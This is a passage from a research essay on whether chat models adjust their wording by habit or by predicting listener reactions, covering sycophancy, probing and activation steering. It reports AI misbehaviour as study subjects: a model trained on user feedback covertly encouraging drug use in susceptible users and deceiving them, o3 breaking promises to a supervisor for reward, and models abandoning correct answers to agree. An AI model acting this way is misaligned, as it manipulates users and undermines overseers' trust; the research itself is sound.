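An experimenter can also add facts about the listener that don't specify a style. Suppose the prompt mentions that the baker's late grandmother wrote the recipe, but doesn't request a softer tone. Criticism of the recipe might now hurt the baker, while criticism of the oven time should hurt no more than before. The prompt can also describe what she knows. If she knows the word "crumb" but has never heard of "creaming", a model that anticipates her confusion should explain only "creaming". However, such facts may still imply a narrow instruction, such as not to criticize the recipe. They can also be evidence about the recipe itself. A recipe that a family has kept for decades is probably good, and the model may blame the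 oven for that reason alone.

These designs are most convincing when the experimenter writes down in advance which words should change and which should not. For the grandmother's recipe, complaints about the amount of sugar should become rarer, comments on baking time should stay as frequent, and the overall warmth of the reply should hardly change. An instruction to be gentle probably wouldn't produce that pattern. Fixing the list also stops the experimenter from searching hundreds of words for a few that happen to differ. But the list can't rule out an equally specific habit, because models have read a lot of tactful writing about family recipes and may have learned to criticize them less without considering how this baker would feel.

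A listener effect that survives all of this shows that the model adapts its reply to the listener, but not how it does so. The forecasting model and the rule model would both produce the −1.2 in the invented experiment, and a model following an implied instruction could too. Telling them apart requires keeping the description of the baker constant and changing which wording would hurt her.

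## Telling a learned habit from a prediction made while answering

Suppose an experimenter keeps the baker the same, changes which wording would hurt her, and still gets the same gentle reply. The reply may then come from a learned habit. On this account, the real reactions of earlier listeners shaped the reply, because training strengthened whatever those listeners liked, and the result also suits people like the baker.

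### Where the habit could come from

Developers usually train a chat model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large amount of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, people or other models compare replies, and the developer adjusts the chat model towards the kind of reply that was preferred. The best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a separate preference model to predict which reply a rater would choose, then rewards the chat model for replies that the preference model scores highly. The preference model explicitly predicts human reactions, but it is usually not used once the chat model is talking to users.

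Raters who like agreement could teach an assistant to be sycophantic, flattering users or siding with them against the facts. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked five assistants to comment on poems, arguments and maths solutions. The comments tended to be more positive when users said they wrote or liked the text. To see whether raters encourage this, they had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's preference data on 23 features, such as truthfulness, and estimated how well each feature predicted the raters' choices. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, although no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6%.

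Optimising for those preferences had mixed effects on sycophancy. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before Anthropic began training it with reinforcement learning, and during that training its comments became more biased towards the user and it repeated more of the user's mistakes. But when Sharma and colleagues sampled several replies from an earlier model and kept the one the preference model scored highest, two kinds of sycophancy fell.

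Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, examined those earlier stages by running three sycophancy tests on saved versions of three small open models. After supervised fine-tuning, every model's score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The largest later increase was in OLMo 3, which agreed with users' opinions 82% of the time before a further stage of reinforcement learning and 94% after it. That kind of training usually checks answers automatically instead of asking raters. When a user disputed a correct answer, the models gave in most often straight after pretraining, 59% to 78% of the time.

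A model that has only been pretrained has never been rewarded for pleasing a listener, but its training data includes many conversations in which people back down when someone contradicts them. The writers may have chosen their words with a listener in mind, and a model that imitates them can reproduce those choices without predicting how a listener will react.

Copying of style may have the same source. Other models besides Llama 3 8B also reuse more of the other speaker's words than people do. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, the excess was significant in 79% of the combinations of 16 models and three dialogue collections. Models with only pretraining generally matched the other speaker's style more than chat-trained models did. If models had learned to match style because listeners like it, we would expect the opposite. The researchers hypothesize that pretraining is responsible,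 since it teaches a model to continue a document consistently and many documents have a single author. They did not test this by changing the training objective.

Other papers give preference training a larger role. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how optimising for preferences can strengthen agreement with the user, and *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of 17 models in which preference training increased sycophancy. The largest of the three models in *Don't Blame The Preferences* has 8 billion parameters, so larger models may differ.

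The raters' preference for agreement is fairly weak, though. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) found that in Anthropic's data the preferred reply was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. In a newer collection with raters from five countries, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. The gap was often largest where the user was right. What the model reads when answering also matters. Across 14 models, placing a matching user profile just before the question raised unwarranted agreement by about 7 percentage points. The model could be using the profile to predict the user's reaction, but the profile could equally trigger a learned habit, and a conversation with a different persona also raised agreement.

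This evidence about training stages doesn't settle how a model picks its words while answering. Training on approval could teach a model either a habit or a general ability to predict what people will like, because both raise approval. The findings make the habit explanation plausible, and they show that even a model never trained with rewards could have such habits.

### Behaviour aimed at susceptible users

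A model can learn to treat listeners differently according to how they react. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Most gave good ratings to sensible advice, but a minority, which Williams and colleagues call "gameable", gave good ratings to encouragement. The background text hinted that the gameable users were gullible or dependent on the therapist, and that the others could make up their own minds.

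Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the trained model encouraged them and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The model may have predicted who would be pleased, or it may have learned a direct link from the hint to encouragement. Either would have earned the same ratings, because the hint and the reaction always went together in training. The targeting also emerged when the text did not describe the gameable users as gullible. Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger.

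They also let the model reason in a hidden scratchpad before it replied. It almost always justified the harmful advice by the user's own well-being, and was often willing to deceive users for their supposed good. Although this resembles planning around a listener, the reasoning may have justified a choice the model would have made anyway, because it reliably ended in whatever training had rewarded, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. A better test would be a user whose background contains the hint but who dislikes encouragement. If the model still encourages this user in its first reply, it is responding to the hint.

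### What a rat expects from a lever

Psychologists who study animals have long had the same problem. A rat presses a lever and receives food. It may press because it expects food and wants it, or because the sight of the lever has come to trigger pressing. *Investigating habits* describes an early experiment by Adams that separates the two:

1. Rats learn to press the lever for food.
2. The experimenter then pairs the food with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, until the rats develop an aversion to it.
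3. The rats return to the lever, which now delivers nothing.

Step 3 leaves out the food because a rat that received it could learn during the test that pressing brings something nasty. The rat has never pressed the lever and then felt sick, so to press less straight away, it has to combine two things it learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that the food is now bad. Psychologists call this test outcome devaluation. Rats with moderate training do press less, but *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* reports that rats with extensive training keep pressing.

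Dickinson (1985) argued that an action becomes a habit when the animal no longer experiences a connection between changes in its behavior and changes in its reward, not because of the amount of training itself. A heavily trained rat loses that experience because it presses the lever so steadily. The same activity can therefore be an action or a habit, depending on how the animal learned it.

A second test breaks the link between the lever and the food without making the food less appealing. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes the usual version of this contingency change, in which the food arrives whether or not the rat presses, and a rat that presses to get the food slows down. The same review describes a refinement of devaluation, in which an animal presses a lever for pellets and pulls a chain for sugar solution, then eats its fill of one of them. An animal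 that is merely less hungry should do less of both, so one that cuts back only on the action that earns the food it is sick of must have expected a particular outcome from each action.

### Changing what the baker's reaction depends on

For a language model, the wording is the action and the baker's reaction is the outcome. An experimenter can change the contingency by teaching the model a new rule about her, for example by including in the prompt her exchanges with earlier judges, in which soft remarks upset her and blunt ones cheered her up. To devalue the outcome, the experimenter keeps her reactions the same but makes them irrelevant to the task. For example, the model might have to help a second judge score the cake. The baker will also see the comments, but the model gets no credit for pleasing her.

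The test measures only the model's first reply, because once the baker has answered, the model can learn from her answer, just as a rat could learn from the spoiled food.

| Change | If the model acts from habit | If it uses predicted reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt words now please her and soft ones upset her | Stays gentle | Turns blunt |
| She reacts the same way to both | Stays gentle | Returns to its usual lean |
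| Her reaction no longer matters to the task | Stays gentle | Returns to its usual lean |
| A different nervous baker, with no new rule | Gentle | Gentle |

The last row is a control. If the model responds bluntly to every nervous baker in the prompt, it has not linked the new rule to this particular baker.

### The nearest experiments so far

No published study seems to have run either test on a listener's reaction to a model's wording. The no-reader experiment by Shapira and colleagues is close to a contingency change, because a user who never sees an answer can't approve of it, but it measured multiple-choice answers rather than wording.

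The closest equivalent of devaluation concerns graders, the automated programs that score a model's outputs during training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. Neither set describes how a model behaves, so the documents contain no behaviour for the model to imitate.

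Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool on a coding task that it could finish only with that tool. A late version of OpenAI's o3, from a training run without safety training, broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding completion, and 9% of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. In log-odds, the gap is about 4.2 for the late version and 0.7 for the early one. A fixed habit of breaking or keeping promises would not produce the late version's gap. Unlike Adams's test, this method involves retraining, but the extra training never rewarded or punished a broken promise.

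This trend is the opposite of the one in rats, whose actions become habits with long training. Dickinson's explanation may account for the difference. An overtrained rat's situation never varies, but o3 probably met many graders that rewarded different things, so its reward kept depending on what it did. If so, a chat model is most likely to form a fixed habit where its raters always agreed. Nearly all raters may prefer a gentle tone with nervous people, in which case training would do little to teach a model anything more specific about the baker.

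In preliminary trials, Højmark and colleagues taught the model only one party's preference and ran into a problem they call belief transfer. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership was taught that European law required a certain coding style, inferred that the leadership wanted it too, and adopted it. Likewise, a model taught that the baker likes bluntness could infer that the developer wants blunt replies. To prevent this, they gave the two parties opposite preferences. Even then, the method sometimes failed to identify the party a model had been trained to please. One model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader's preferences on three of four kinds of task, perhaps because it had learned its role poorly.

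In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) used the prompt to change the value of the outcome at stake. They had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes to learn which ones each model ranked highly. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. Judges who could not see the prize preferred the entry written for the high-ranked prize 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Entries written with an added exhortation to do well won 76.8% of their comparisons, so the models had room to improve.

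By the standard of the rat experiments, these models wrote without regard to the value of the outcome. But a prize that depends on winning a competition is a more distant consequence than a reader's feelings, and a ranking from forced choices may be a poor guide to what a model pursues elsewhere. When the prize was a harmful cause, the models wrote worse than with no prize, winning 40.5% of comparisons. This could reflect sensitivity to the outcome or a habit of reluctance about such topics learned in safety training.

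### When the first reply changes

In Zhou and Ackerman's work, an exhortation changed the writing when the value of the outcome did not. The baker test could have a similar problem, because if the prompt states that the baker prefers bluntness, the model may treat this as an implied instruction. A capable model may also recognise such a statement as a test and do what the evaluator seems to want, which is one reason Højmark and colleagues put the information into documents instead.

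An experimenter can teach a model a listener's taste without stating it. In *The Value Axis* (2026), a model rewrites a paragraph to satisfy a criterion that it never sees, such as including a metaphor, and the user answers only +1 or −1. After a few turns, the model can copy earlier rewrites that scored +1. It would then have formed a new habit within the prompt, without retraining, and its next rewrite would look as if the model had predicted what the user will like.

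Both problems shrink if the experimenter follows Adams more closely and teaches the two facts separately. Suppose the prompt contains old conversations in which judges called the baker's cakes "dense" about as often as "heavy". She laughed at "dense" and went quiet at "heavy". A note from her sister then explains what these reactions mean. In one version, the baker laughs when she is pleased and goes quiet when she is hurt. In the other, she laughs when she is hurt and goes quiet when she finds a comment useful. The experimenter compares how often the model writes "dense" in its first reply:

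$$D = \operatorname{logit} P(\text{dense} \mid \text{laughter is good}) - \operatorname{logit} P(\text{dense} \mid \text{laughter is bad})$$

The logit is the log-odds, so if the model writes "dense" 70% of the time in the first version and 30% in the second, *D* is about 1.7. Swapping the two words in half of the prompts cancels any general tendency to write one of them more often.

A habit from training gives a *D* of zero, because it was formed without information about what makes this baker laugh. So does a habit that the model picks up from the old conversations, since they are identical in both versions. The note mentions neither word, so the model can't find the right one just by following the note. It might read the note as a request to avoid whatever makes her laugh, but it would still have to predict which word does that. A clearly positive *D* would therefore be good evidence that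 such a prediction affected the choice of word, at least in a puzzle that draws attention to her reactions. Ordinary conversations with nervous bakers don't draw attention to their reactions, and the model might still rely on habit in them.

### When the first reply stays the same

A reply that doesn't change is harder to interpret. In animal and human research, devaluation sometimes fails, and *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) shows that researchers then mistake goal-directed actions for habits. A rat that never developed an aversion to the food has no reason to stop pressing the lever. To check for the same problem in a model, researchers can ask it, in a separate conversation with the same prompt, how the baker would take each word. If it answers wrongly, an unchanged reply isn't evidence for or against a habit. If it answers correctly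 and still writes the hurtful word, it could predict the reaction but didn't use that prediction in its reply.

Even with a successful check, insensitivity alone doesn't prove a habit. Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, argue that researchers must also show what triggers the behaviour. They trained rats to make a different response to each of two signals, both for the same reward. The rats' responses depended on the signal and did not fall when the reward lost its value. For the baker, this would mean finding the cue that triggers the gentle tone, perhaps her apologies, and showing that the tone changes with the cue while her reaction to each wording stays the same.

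The contingency test has worked less well in people. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) state their result in their title, *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*. A model that passes one test should therefore also be given the other.

### Habits that store a forecast

A habit can also contain a compressed prediction. If gentle words have pleased nervous people thousands of times, training may leave the model with something like a stored score that is high for gentle wording with nervous listeners. The score summarises how people reacted in the past without representing any particular reaction, such as hurt or laughter. *The Value Axis* looks for a related signal by comparing the model's activations before and after the user's score changes. The resulting direction reflects how well the model is doing in the conversation, and a model could use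 such a signal to choose words without anticipating what the user will feel.

Whether a stored score counts as a predicted reaction depends partly on definition, because the score estimates how well a type of listener, rather than this particular one, will receive a reply. The tests distinguish stored scores from predicted reactions by behaviour. *Integrating cortico-limbic-basal ganglia architectures for learning model-based and model-free navigation strategies* explains that "goal-directed" and "habitual" are operational terms, which researchers can safely apply only after seeing whether the animal responds to a change in the outcome. The sister's note leaves the model's stored score for "dense" unchanged but immediately changes the value of a prediction that the word will make the baker laugh.

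A stored score is less flexible than a forecast, but it can harm the listeners it fits just as much. The therapist model could have learned only to give encouragement a high score whenever a certain hint appeared, and it would still have urged susceptible users towards drugs.

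## Reading and steering the model's picture of its user

When an experimenter writes in the prompt that the baker is nervous, the model may treat the sentence as a request to be gentle. Steering avoids this problem because the experimenter leaves the prompt alone and changes the activations that seem to represent the baker's nervousness while the model writes its reply. If the reply becomes gentler, the change can't be a response to an added sentence. But the experimenter has to establish what those activations represent, which is harder than checking what a sentence means.

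### From labelled conversations to a steering vector

For the baker's nervousness, the procedure would go like this:

1. Collect many conversations and label each user as nervous or calm. The labels can come from the users themselves, from human readers or from another language model.
2. Train a linear probe on the model's activations *h* at one layer, taken at the last token or averaged over the message. The probe finds a direction *v* and a constant *b* such that *v·h + b* is high for nervous users and low for calm ones.
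3. Choose a strength α and add α*v* to the activations while the model writes. A positive α pushes towards "nervous" and a negative one pushes away from it.
4. Generate replies to the same prompts at several strengths, including zero, and again with control vectors.
5. Have judges score the replies for gentleness without knowing which vector was in place.

Step 3 automatically raises the probe's score at that layer by α times the squared length of *v*, so only the replies can show whether steering affected the model's output. A small α may do nothing and a very large one produces gibberish, so it's best to choose α on different prompts from those used to measure the result.

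In 2024, Yida Chen and colleagues at Harvard applied this method to Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open model from Meta. They used conversations in which chatbots played users of different ages, genders, education levels and socioeconomic statuses. They wrote 30 questions for each attribute, steered the model's answers, and had GPT-4 judge whether the answers had shifted towards the intended kind of user. When they steered the model towards "poor", for example, it planned cheaper trips.

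The researchers trained two sets of probes. For the reading probes, they added a prompt asking the model about the user and recorded the activations there. For the control probes, they recorded activations at the end of the user's own message. The reading probes identified users more accurately, but the control probes worked better for steering.

*What Kind of User Are You?*, a 2025 follow-up by Chen, Wu and colleagues, recast the experiment as a causal mediation analysis with the user model as the mediator. To measure how the prompt affects the user model, they used probes to see how a user's attributes change the activations, and deleted single words to see how much each one changed the probe's prediction. To measure how the user model affects the reply, they steered several open models on 120 requests. Steering had the same effects as stating the user's attributes in the prompt, and the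 prices of the items a model suggested changed step by step as they raised the user's represented status.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the user model plays a causal role in the replies. The steering results support a causal effect of some user-related signal on the reply. They are less informative about the natural indirect effect, because measuring it requires setting the user model to the value it would have had with a different prompt, whereas a steering vector shifts it by an amount the experimenter chooses. The match with stated attributes suggests that this amount was realistic, although a stated attribute can also act as an implied instruction.

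### How much the words alone can predict

These probes were very accurate, but their accuracy might have little to do with any inference by the model. If every nervous baker in the probes' training data writes "sorry" and nobody else does, a probe could identify nervous bakers perfectly from activations that only record which words occurred. Chen and colleagues ran into a related problem when they tried to include non-binary users. They dropped the category because the generated conversations and the resulting classifiers confused gender identity with sexual orientation.

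Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading every probe score against two reference points. The floor is the score that a predictor reaches from a simple description of the input, such as counts of short sequences of words and letters. The ceiling is the best score that anyone could reach from the full input. The gap between them is the headroom, and a probe can show that the model has added something only by scoring within it:

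$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

Earlier researchers found, for instance, that probes can read the coordinates of places from Llama-2's activations. The probe explained 91% of the variance in the largest version of the model, but Garg explained 61% from the spelling of the place names. With the ceiling set to 1, the probe recovers (0.91 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61), or 77%, of the variance that spelling leaves unexplained, so the original claim is well supported.

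The 2024 user probes do much worse. Garg trained a classifier on the wording of the same conversations, without any language model. The table compares its accuracy with that of the published probes. "Guessing" means always naming the most common group.

| Attribute | Guessing | Wording alone | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
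| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The reading probes all score within the floor's margin of error, and the control probes all score below the floor. The wording classifier still reached an accuracy of 0.91 to 0.98 when given only the user's messages. When Garg trained the classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama's, accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90, so the classifier had partly learned how GPT-3.5 writes when it plays a young or wealthy person.

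The chatbots had written these conversations to display each attribute, so almost any method would do well on them. The scores therefore neither establish nor rule out that Llama-2-Chat forms a picture of its user. Garg's analysis also doesn't test whether the model uses what a probe reads, so it doesn't undermine the steering results. If adding a vector makes the suggested trip cheaper, that effect is real however the experimenter found the vector. But the vector might represent either a poor user or the phrases that a chatbot gives to a poor character.

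Testing a probe on a different kind of text helps separate these possibilities. In Garg's example, which concerns probes for whether a statement is true, a wording classifier trained on number comparisons scored 0.49 on translations from Spanish, no better than guessing, while the published probes scored 0.97. The nearest evidence for user attributes comes from Chen and colleagues, whose probes were trained on invented users and identified the self-reported gender of real Reddit users with 89.5% accuracy. This is more convincing than the scores in the table, but men and women on Reddit may also write about different subjects, so someone would have to compute a floor for those comments.

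Other probes transfer poorly to natural conversations. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on prompts in which a sentence revealed the user's attribute. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 on more prompts of that kind but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations. A probe trained on messages in which bakers write "I'm nervous" may therefore miss the nervousness of a baker who only apologises a lot.

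A low probe score can also mislead, because the input may contain too little information for any probe to score well. Garg trained small networks to pool the results of several studies and used a probe to read how precise the pooled evidence was. On noisier data, the probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the highest achievable score also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The share of the available headroom that the probe captured therefore hardly changed (78% before, 82% after). Similarly, a probe for nervousness may score low on two-line messages because they reveal little about the user.

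### Steering what the model assumes a user wants

A user's wants are closer to the baker's case than traits like age are. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) studied models' assumptions about these wants in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*. They focused on social sycophancy, the tendency to affirm people who ask things like "am I in the wrong?". They suspected that models do this because they assume the user is looking for reassurance.

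They began by asking models to describe the user. In posts where people asked whether they had behaved badly, the phrase "seeking validation" turned up in 28% of GPT-4o's descriptions and 27% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The models also rated each user from 0 to 1 on nine scales. Cheng and colleagues predicted that six of these assumptions would increase sycophancy:

- The user is seeking emotional support.
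- The user is seeking validation.
- The user is seeking companionship.
- The user is seeking a sense of belonging.
- The user is right.
- The user knows more about the situation than the model does.

They expected the other three, that the user is seeking information, practical help or objectivity, to reduce it.

The ratings correlated with sycophancy in the replies that followed. Models that rated the need for emotional support higher wrote more validating replies (rank correlation 0.62). But each model wrote its ratings and its reply in the same output, and writing the ratings sometimes made the reply more sycophantic than usual. As with the reminders in the SimpleToM experiments, putting an assumption into words can itself change the reply.

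Cheng and colleagues trained 63 probes on the activations of two Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters, to predict the ratings from the user's message. On average, the probes explained 64% of the variance in the larger model and 50% in the smaller. The probes for emotional support did best, explaining 91% and 77%.

The ratings, which record a model's assumptions about the user, came from several models, so many of these probes use Llama's activations to predict GPT-4o's or Gemini's ratings. They predicted these nearly as well as Llama's own. In the larger model, the scores for telling high ratings from low ones were 0.81 for Gemini, 0.82 for GPT-4o and 0.85 for Llama (0.5 is guessing). Much of what the probes detect may therefore be a property of the message that any capable model would also detect, and only a small part may be specific to Llama's representation of the user.

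Cheng and colleagues checked the probes by adding a sentence to 300 prompts. The sentence either stated an assumption, such as "Assume the user is seeking emotional support", or denied it by adding "not". All but two of the probes gave a higher score to the statement than to the denial. The two sentences share nearly all their words, so a probe that responded only to the topic of emotional support would score them alike. Because the check compared probe scores and not replies, it supports the names given to the probes but doesn't show whether the assumptions affect what the model writes.

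To address that question, Cheng and colleagues ran a steering experiment in which they added each probe's direction at strengths from −4 to 4. A language model rated the replies from 1 to 5 for three kinds of sycophancy: validation (affirming the user's feelings), indirectness (offering suggestions instead of clear statements), and framing (accepting a questionable premise). For each assumption, the table gives the lowest and highest rank correlation between steering strength and rating across its seven probes.

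| Assumption steered | Validation | Indirectness | Framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks emotional support | 1.00 for all seven | 0.96 to 1.00 | −0.75 to 0.75 |
| Seeks information | −1.00 to −0.79 | −1.00 to 1.00 | −1.00 to −0.57 |
| Is right | −0.58 to 1.00 | −0.86 to 0.64 | 0.00 to 0.93 |
| Seeks objectivity | −0.75 to 0.00 | 0.64 to 1.00 | −0.75 to 0.75 |

A correlation of 1 means that every increase in strength raised the rating, but it does not measure how far the rating rose. A rating that rises in even steps from 2.0 to 2.1 gives the same correlation as one that rises from 1 to 5. Cheng and colleagues call the overall change in framing small.

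With that reservation, the first two rows are what one would expect if assumed wants influence the replies. Steering towards emotional support always made replies more validating, and steering towards information made them less so. The "is right" row fits less well. A model that thinks the user is right should accept the user's premises, but only some of the probes had that effect, and others had hardly any. Directions with the same name can also have opposite effects. In the smaller Llama model, the validation-seeking direction trained on GPT-4o's ratings made replies more direct (−0.96), while the one trained on the model's own, less reliable ratings made them more indirect (1.00).

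Cheng and colleagues expected that steering a model to assume that the user wants an objective view would make it less sycophantic. Instead its replies became more indirect, and on factual questions it tended to go along with users' mistakes more often. They suggest that less objectivity means more opinion, and that opinionated replies are more direct. If so, the objectivity-seeking vector may encode only a balanced, noncommittal style, with phrases like "you might consider", and no assumption about the user. Alternatively, the steering may have changed the assumption as intended, but the model interpreted "objective" as "weigh both sides", in which case the hypothesis was wrong about what follows from the assumption.

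Asking the steered models about the user gives limited evidence on whether steering changes their assumptions. If it does, their descriptions of the user should change too. The description moved steadily in the expected direction for 17 of 27 probes in the larger model, but for only 15 of 36 in the smaller one. For the rest, steering either left the stated assumption unchanged or changed it erratically, which would be unlikely if the vector represented only that assumption.

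Cheng and colleagues also trained probes on sycophancy itself. Steering with these reduced sycophancy about as well as steering with the assumption probes did, but it lowered the general quality of the replies by more than half on an automatic measure. The assumption probes lowered it by about 10% at most. Cheng and colleagues take this difference as a sign that assumptions mediate sycophancy. It is a good practical reason to steer assumptions, but a direction could do less damage for reasons unrelated to its place in the causal chain. They acknowledge that an unidentified mediator may be at work, or that the directions may capture linguistic features that accompany the assumptions.

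The researchers also investigated where the models' assumptions come from. Participants read questions that sought reassurance, such as whether an outfit looks okay. When the question was for another person, 94% of answers said the asker wanted reassurance or comfort, compared with 58% when participants imagined asking an AI. The models' assumptions were closer to what people expect of each other, presumably because the models learned from conversations between people. A model's inference about what a user wants could therefore be as much a product of training as its habit of answering gently.

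### Giving up a correct answer

The effect of steering is much easier to see on arithmetic problems, which have a right answer, than in ratings from 1 to 5, which depend on the judge. A forum post, *Llama will abandon a correct answer if it thinks you're educated*, describes an arithmetic experiment using the education direction from the 2024 study. Llama-2-13b-chat has correctly answered a school maths problem, and the user disagrees without giving a reason. For example, the model answers 18 and the user says they are quite sure the answer is 22. The experimenter steered the model towards "college-educated" or equally far in the opposite direction on 1,000 problems, then ran a smaller version in which the model was wrong and the user was right.

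| Steering | Gives in to a wrong user | Accepts a right user's correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 86% |
| Towards "educated" | 97% | 99.5% |
| Towards "uneducated" | 39% | 64% |
| Random direction, same size | No change | 85% |

These effects are large, and the random-direction control shows that an arbitrary disturbance doesn't produce them. The vector made the model more deferential whether or not the user was right. The model's concessions were shortest in the condition where it conceded most often, so the vector did not make it check its work.

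Commenters on the post disagreed about whether this is a fault. One argued that a coding assistant should back down when challenged by an expert but stand firm with a novice. The reply was that a user's competence may be a reason to check again, but the assistant should then base its answer on the result of that check.

Either view is compatible with several mechanisms. The model may treat an educated person's claim as better evidence, much as the models in Shapira and colleagues' experiments gave more weight to credible sources. It may have a habit of deferring to educated people. Or it may predict that an educated user would resent a contradiction, though the experiment didn't measure such a prediction. The vector may also represent a confident, formal register rather than education, since Garg's classifier could identify a user's education from wording more accurately than the control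 probe did. Steering towards "older" or "wealthier" with the same strength would have been a useful comparison. The experiment also used only one task and one model from 2023, a limitation noted in the post.

### What else the vector changes

Steering with a nervousness vector might make the reply to the baker gentler without changing how the model represents her. Conversations with nervous users contain soft, hesitant language, so the vector may encode that style and affect the output directly. It may also change several other things.

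Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured these side effects in *When Steering Shifts Discourse*. They steered three open models with 11 vectors for behaviours such as seeking wealth or preferring immediate rewards. A language model then compared steered and unsteered texts on 15 features unrelated to those behaviours, including formality, emotional tone, repetition and depth of reasoning. Of the 495 combinations of model, vector and feature, 424 showed a significant shift. Steered texts were generally more ambiguous, contradicted themselves more and used more metaphors.

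Perplexity, a standard measure of how predictable a text is, would not have revealed this, because its correlation with the 15 features never exceeded 0.38. A steered reply to the baker could read well and still be less formal and more emotional than the unsteered one, and a judge might score both changes as gentleness.

Adarsh and colleagues added a second vector that pushed the affected feature back. This undid about 78% of the shifts they targeted and preserved the steered behaviour in about 93% of the texts. The same technique would be a good test in the baker example. If the reply to her loses its extra gentleness when the experimenter restores the original level of formality, the first vector was mostly changing the register. Their vectors represented behaviours, so vectors for user traits may have more or fewer side effects.

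Strong steering can also move the activations outside their usual range. The later layers then receive input unlike anything from training, and their response may be poor evidence of how the model behaves in normal conversations. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, quality was nearly stable up to a steering strength of 4 and dropped sharply at 8. Even within the usual range, steering may create a combination that never occurs naturally, such as activations that represent a terrified user when the user's message is cheerful.

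### Controls for a steering experiment

The simplest control is a random vector of the same length as the real one, since a shorter vector might have less effect just because of its length. The random vector had no effect in the maths experiment, but random vectors can change a model's outputs. Holmov and colleagues steered three models' representations of the user and counted how often their answers to multiple-choice questions about the user flipped. Random vectors flipped 13% of the answers in Llama-3.1-8B and 27% in Qwen3-8B, which was unusually easy to disturb.

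A random vector is still a lenient comparison, because in a space with thousands of dimensions it will be almost at right angles to every direction the model uses. A vector for an unrelated attribute, such as the baker's age, is stricter, because it lies along a direction the model uses and comes from the same kind of data. If "older" softens the reply as much as "nervous" does, the effect isn't specific to nervousness.

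The experimenter should also check whether steering nervousness changes the model's answers about the baker's age, income and education. When Holmov and colleagues steered one attribute in Llama, 78% of the answers about it flipped, but so did 37% of the answers about the 12 other attributes. Some of these other changes may be reasonable, since a model that takes a user to be a teenager should also revise its guess about their education. But any of the attributes that changed could then be the cause of an effect on the reply.

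Another check is to vary the strength and sign of the steering. An effect that appears at low strength, grows steadily with strength, and reverses when the sign is flipped is less likely to result from damage to the model than one that appears only at the highest strength.

### Directions that predict and directions that control

The control probes in the 2024 study were less accurate than the reading probes at reading users, but they steered the model better. To see how this can happen, suppose two numbers in the activations vary with the user's nervousness. One, *p*, tracks the apologies in the message, but later layers don't use it. The other, *q*, is a noisier signal of nervousness, but later layers do use it, and each unit of *q* raises the log-odds of a gentle reply by 2.

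A probe trained to recognise nervous users will give most of its weight to the cleaner number, say 0.9 to *p* and 0.1 to *q*. A push of length 1 along that direction moves *q* by only 0.11 and raises the log-odds of gentleness by 0.22. The same push along *q* alone would raise them by 2, although *q* alone would make a worse probe. An experimenter who steered with the probe's direction might conclude that the model hardly uses the baker's nervousness, when the model actually uses it a great deal.

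Conversely, a direction could control gentleness very well while carrying no information about the baker, for example if it is close to the output and switches on soft wording.

Holmov and colleagues designed their method to address this problem. A model first reads a conversation and answers multiple-choice questions about the user. One matrix compresses the model's activations into 128 numbers, and another writes those numbers into a second copy of the model, which has not seen the conversation. Training adjusts only these two matrices, until the second copy gives the same answers about the user as the first. The method therefore selects directions that both hold information about the user and can change the model's answers.

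Probes read the user's attributes almost as well from the 128 numbers as from the full activations, with scores within 4% of each other. When steering Llama-3.1-8B, however, the compressed directions produced the 78% of flips mentioned above, while directions computed from the full activations produced only 21% at the same length. A weak steering result, such as Sobotka and colleagues' mixed results with beliefs about opponents, may therefore mean that the experimenter steered along the wrong direction.

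Most of these results concern the model's answers to questions about the user. Holmov and colleagues also report that changing a model's inference about the user's intent changed whether it refused the same harmful request. This intervention affected a reply, but it again steered a belief about the user, not a prediction of how the user would react to a refusal.

### From traits and wants to reactions

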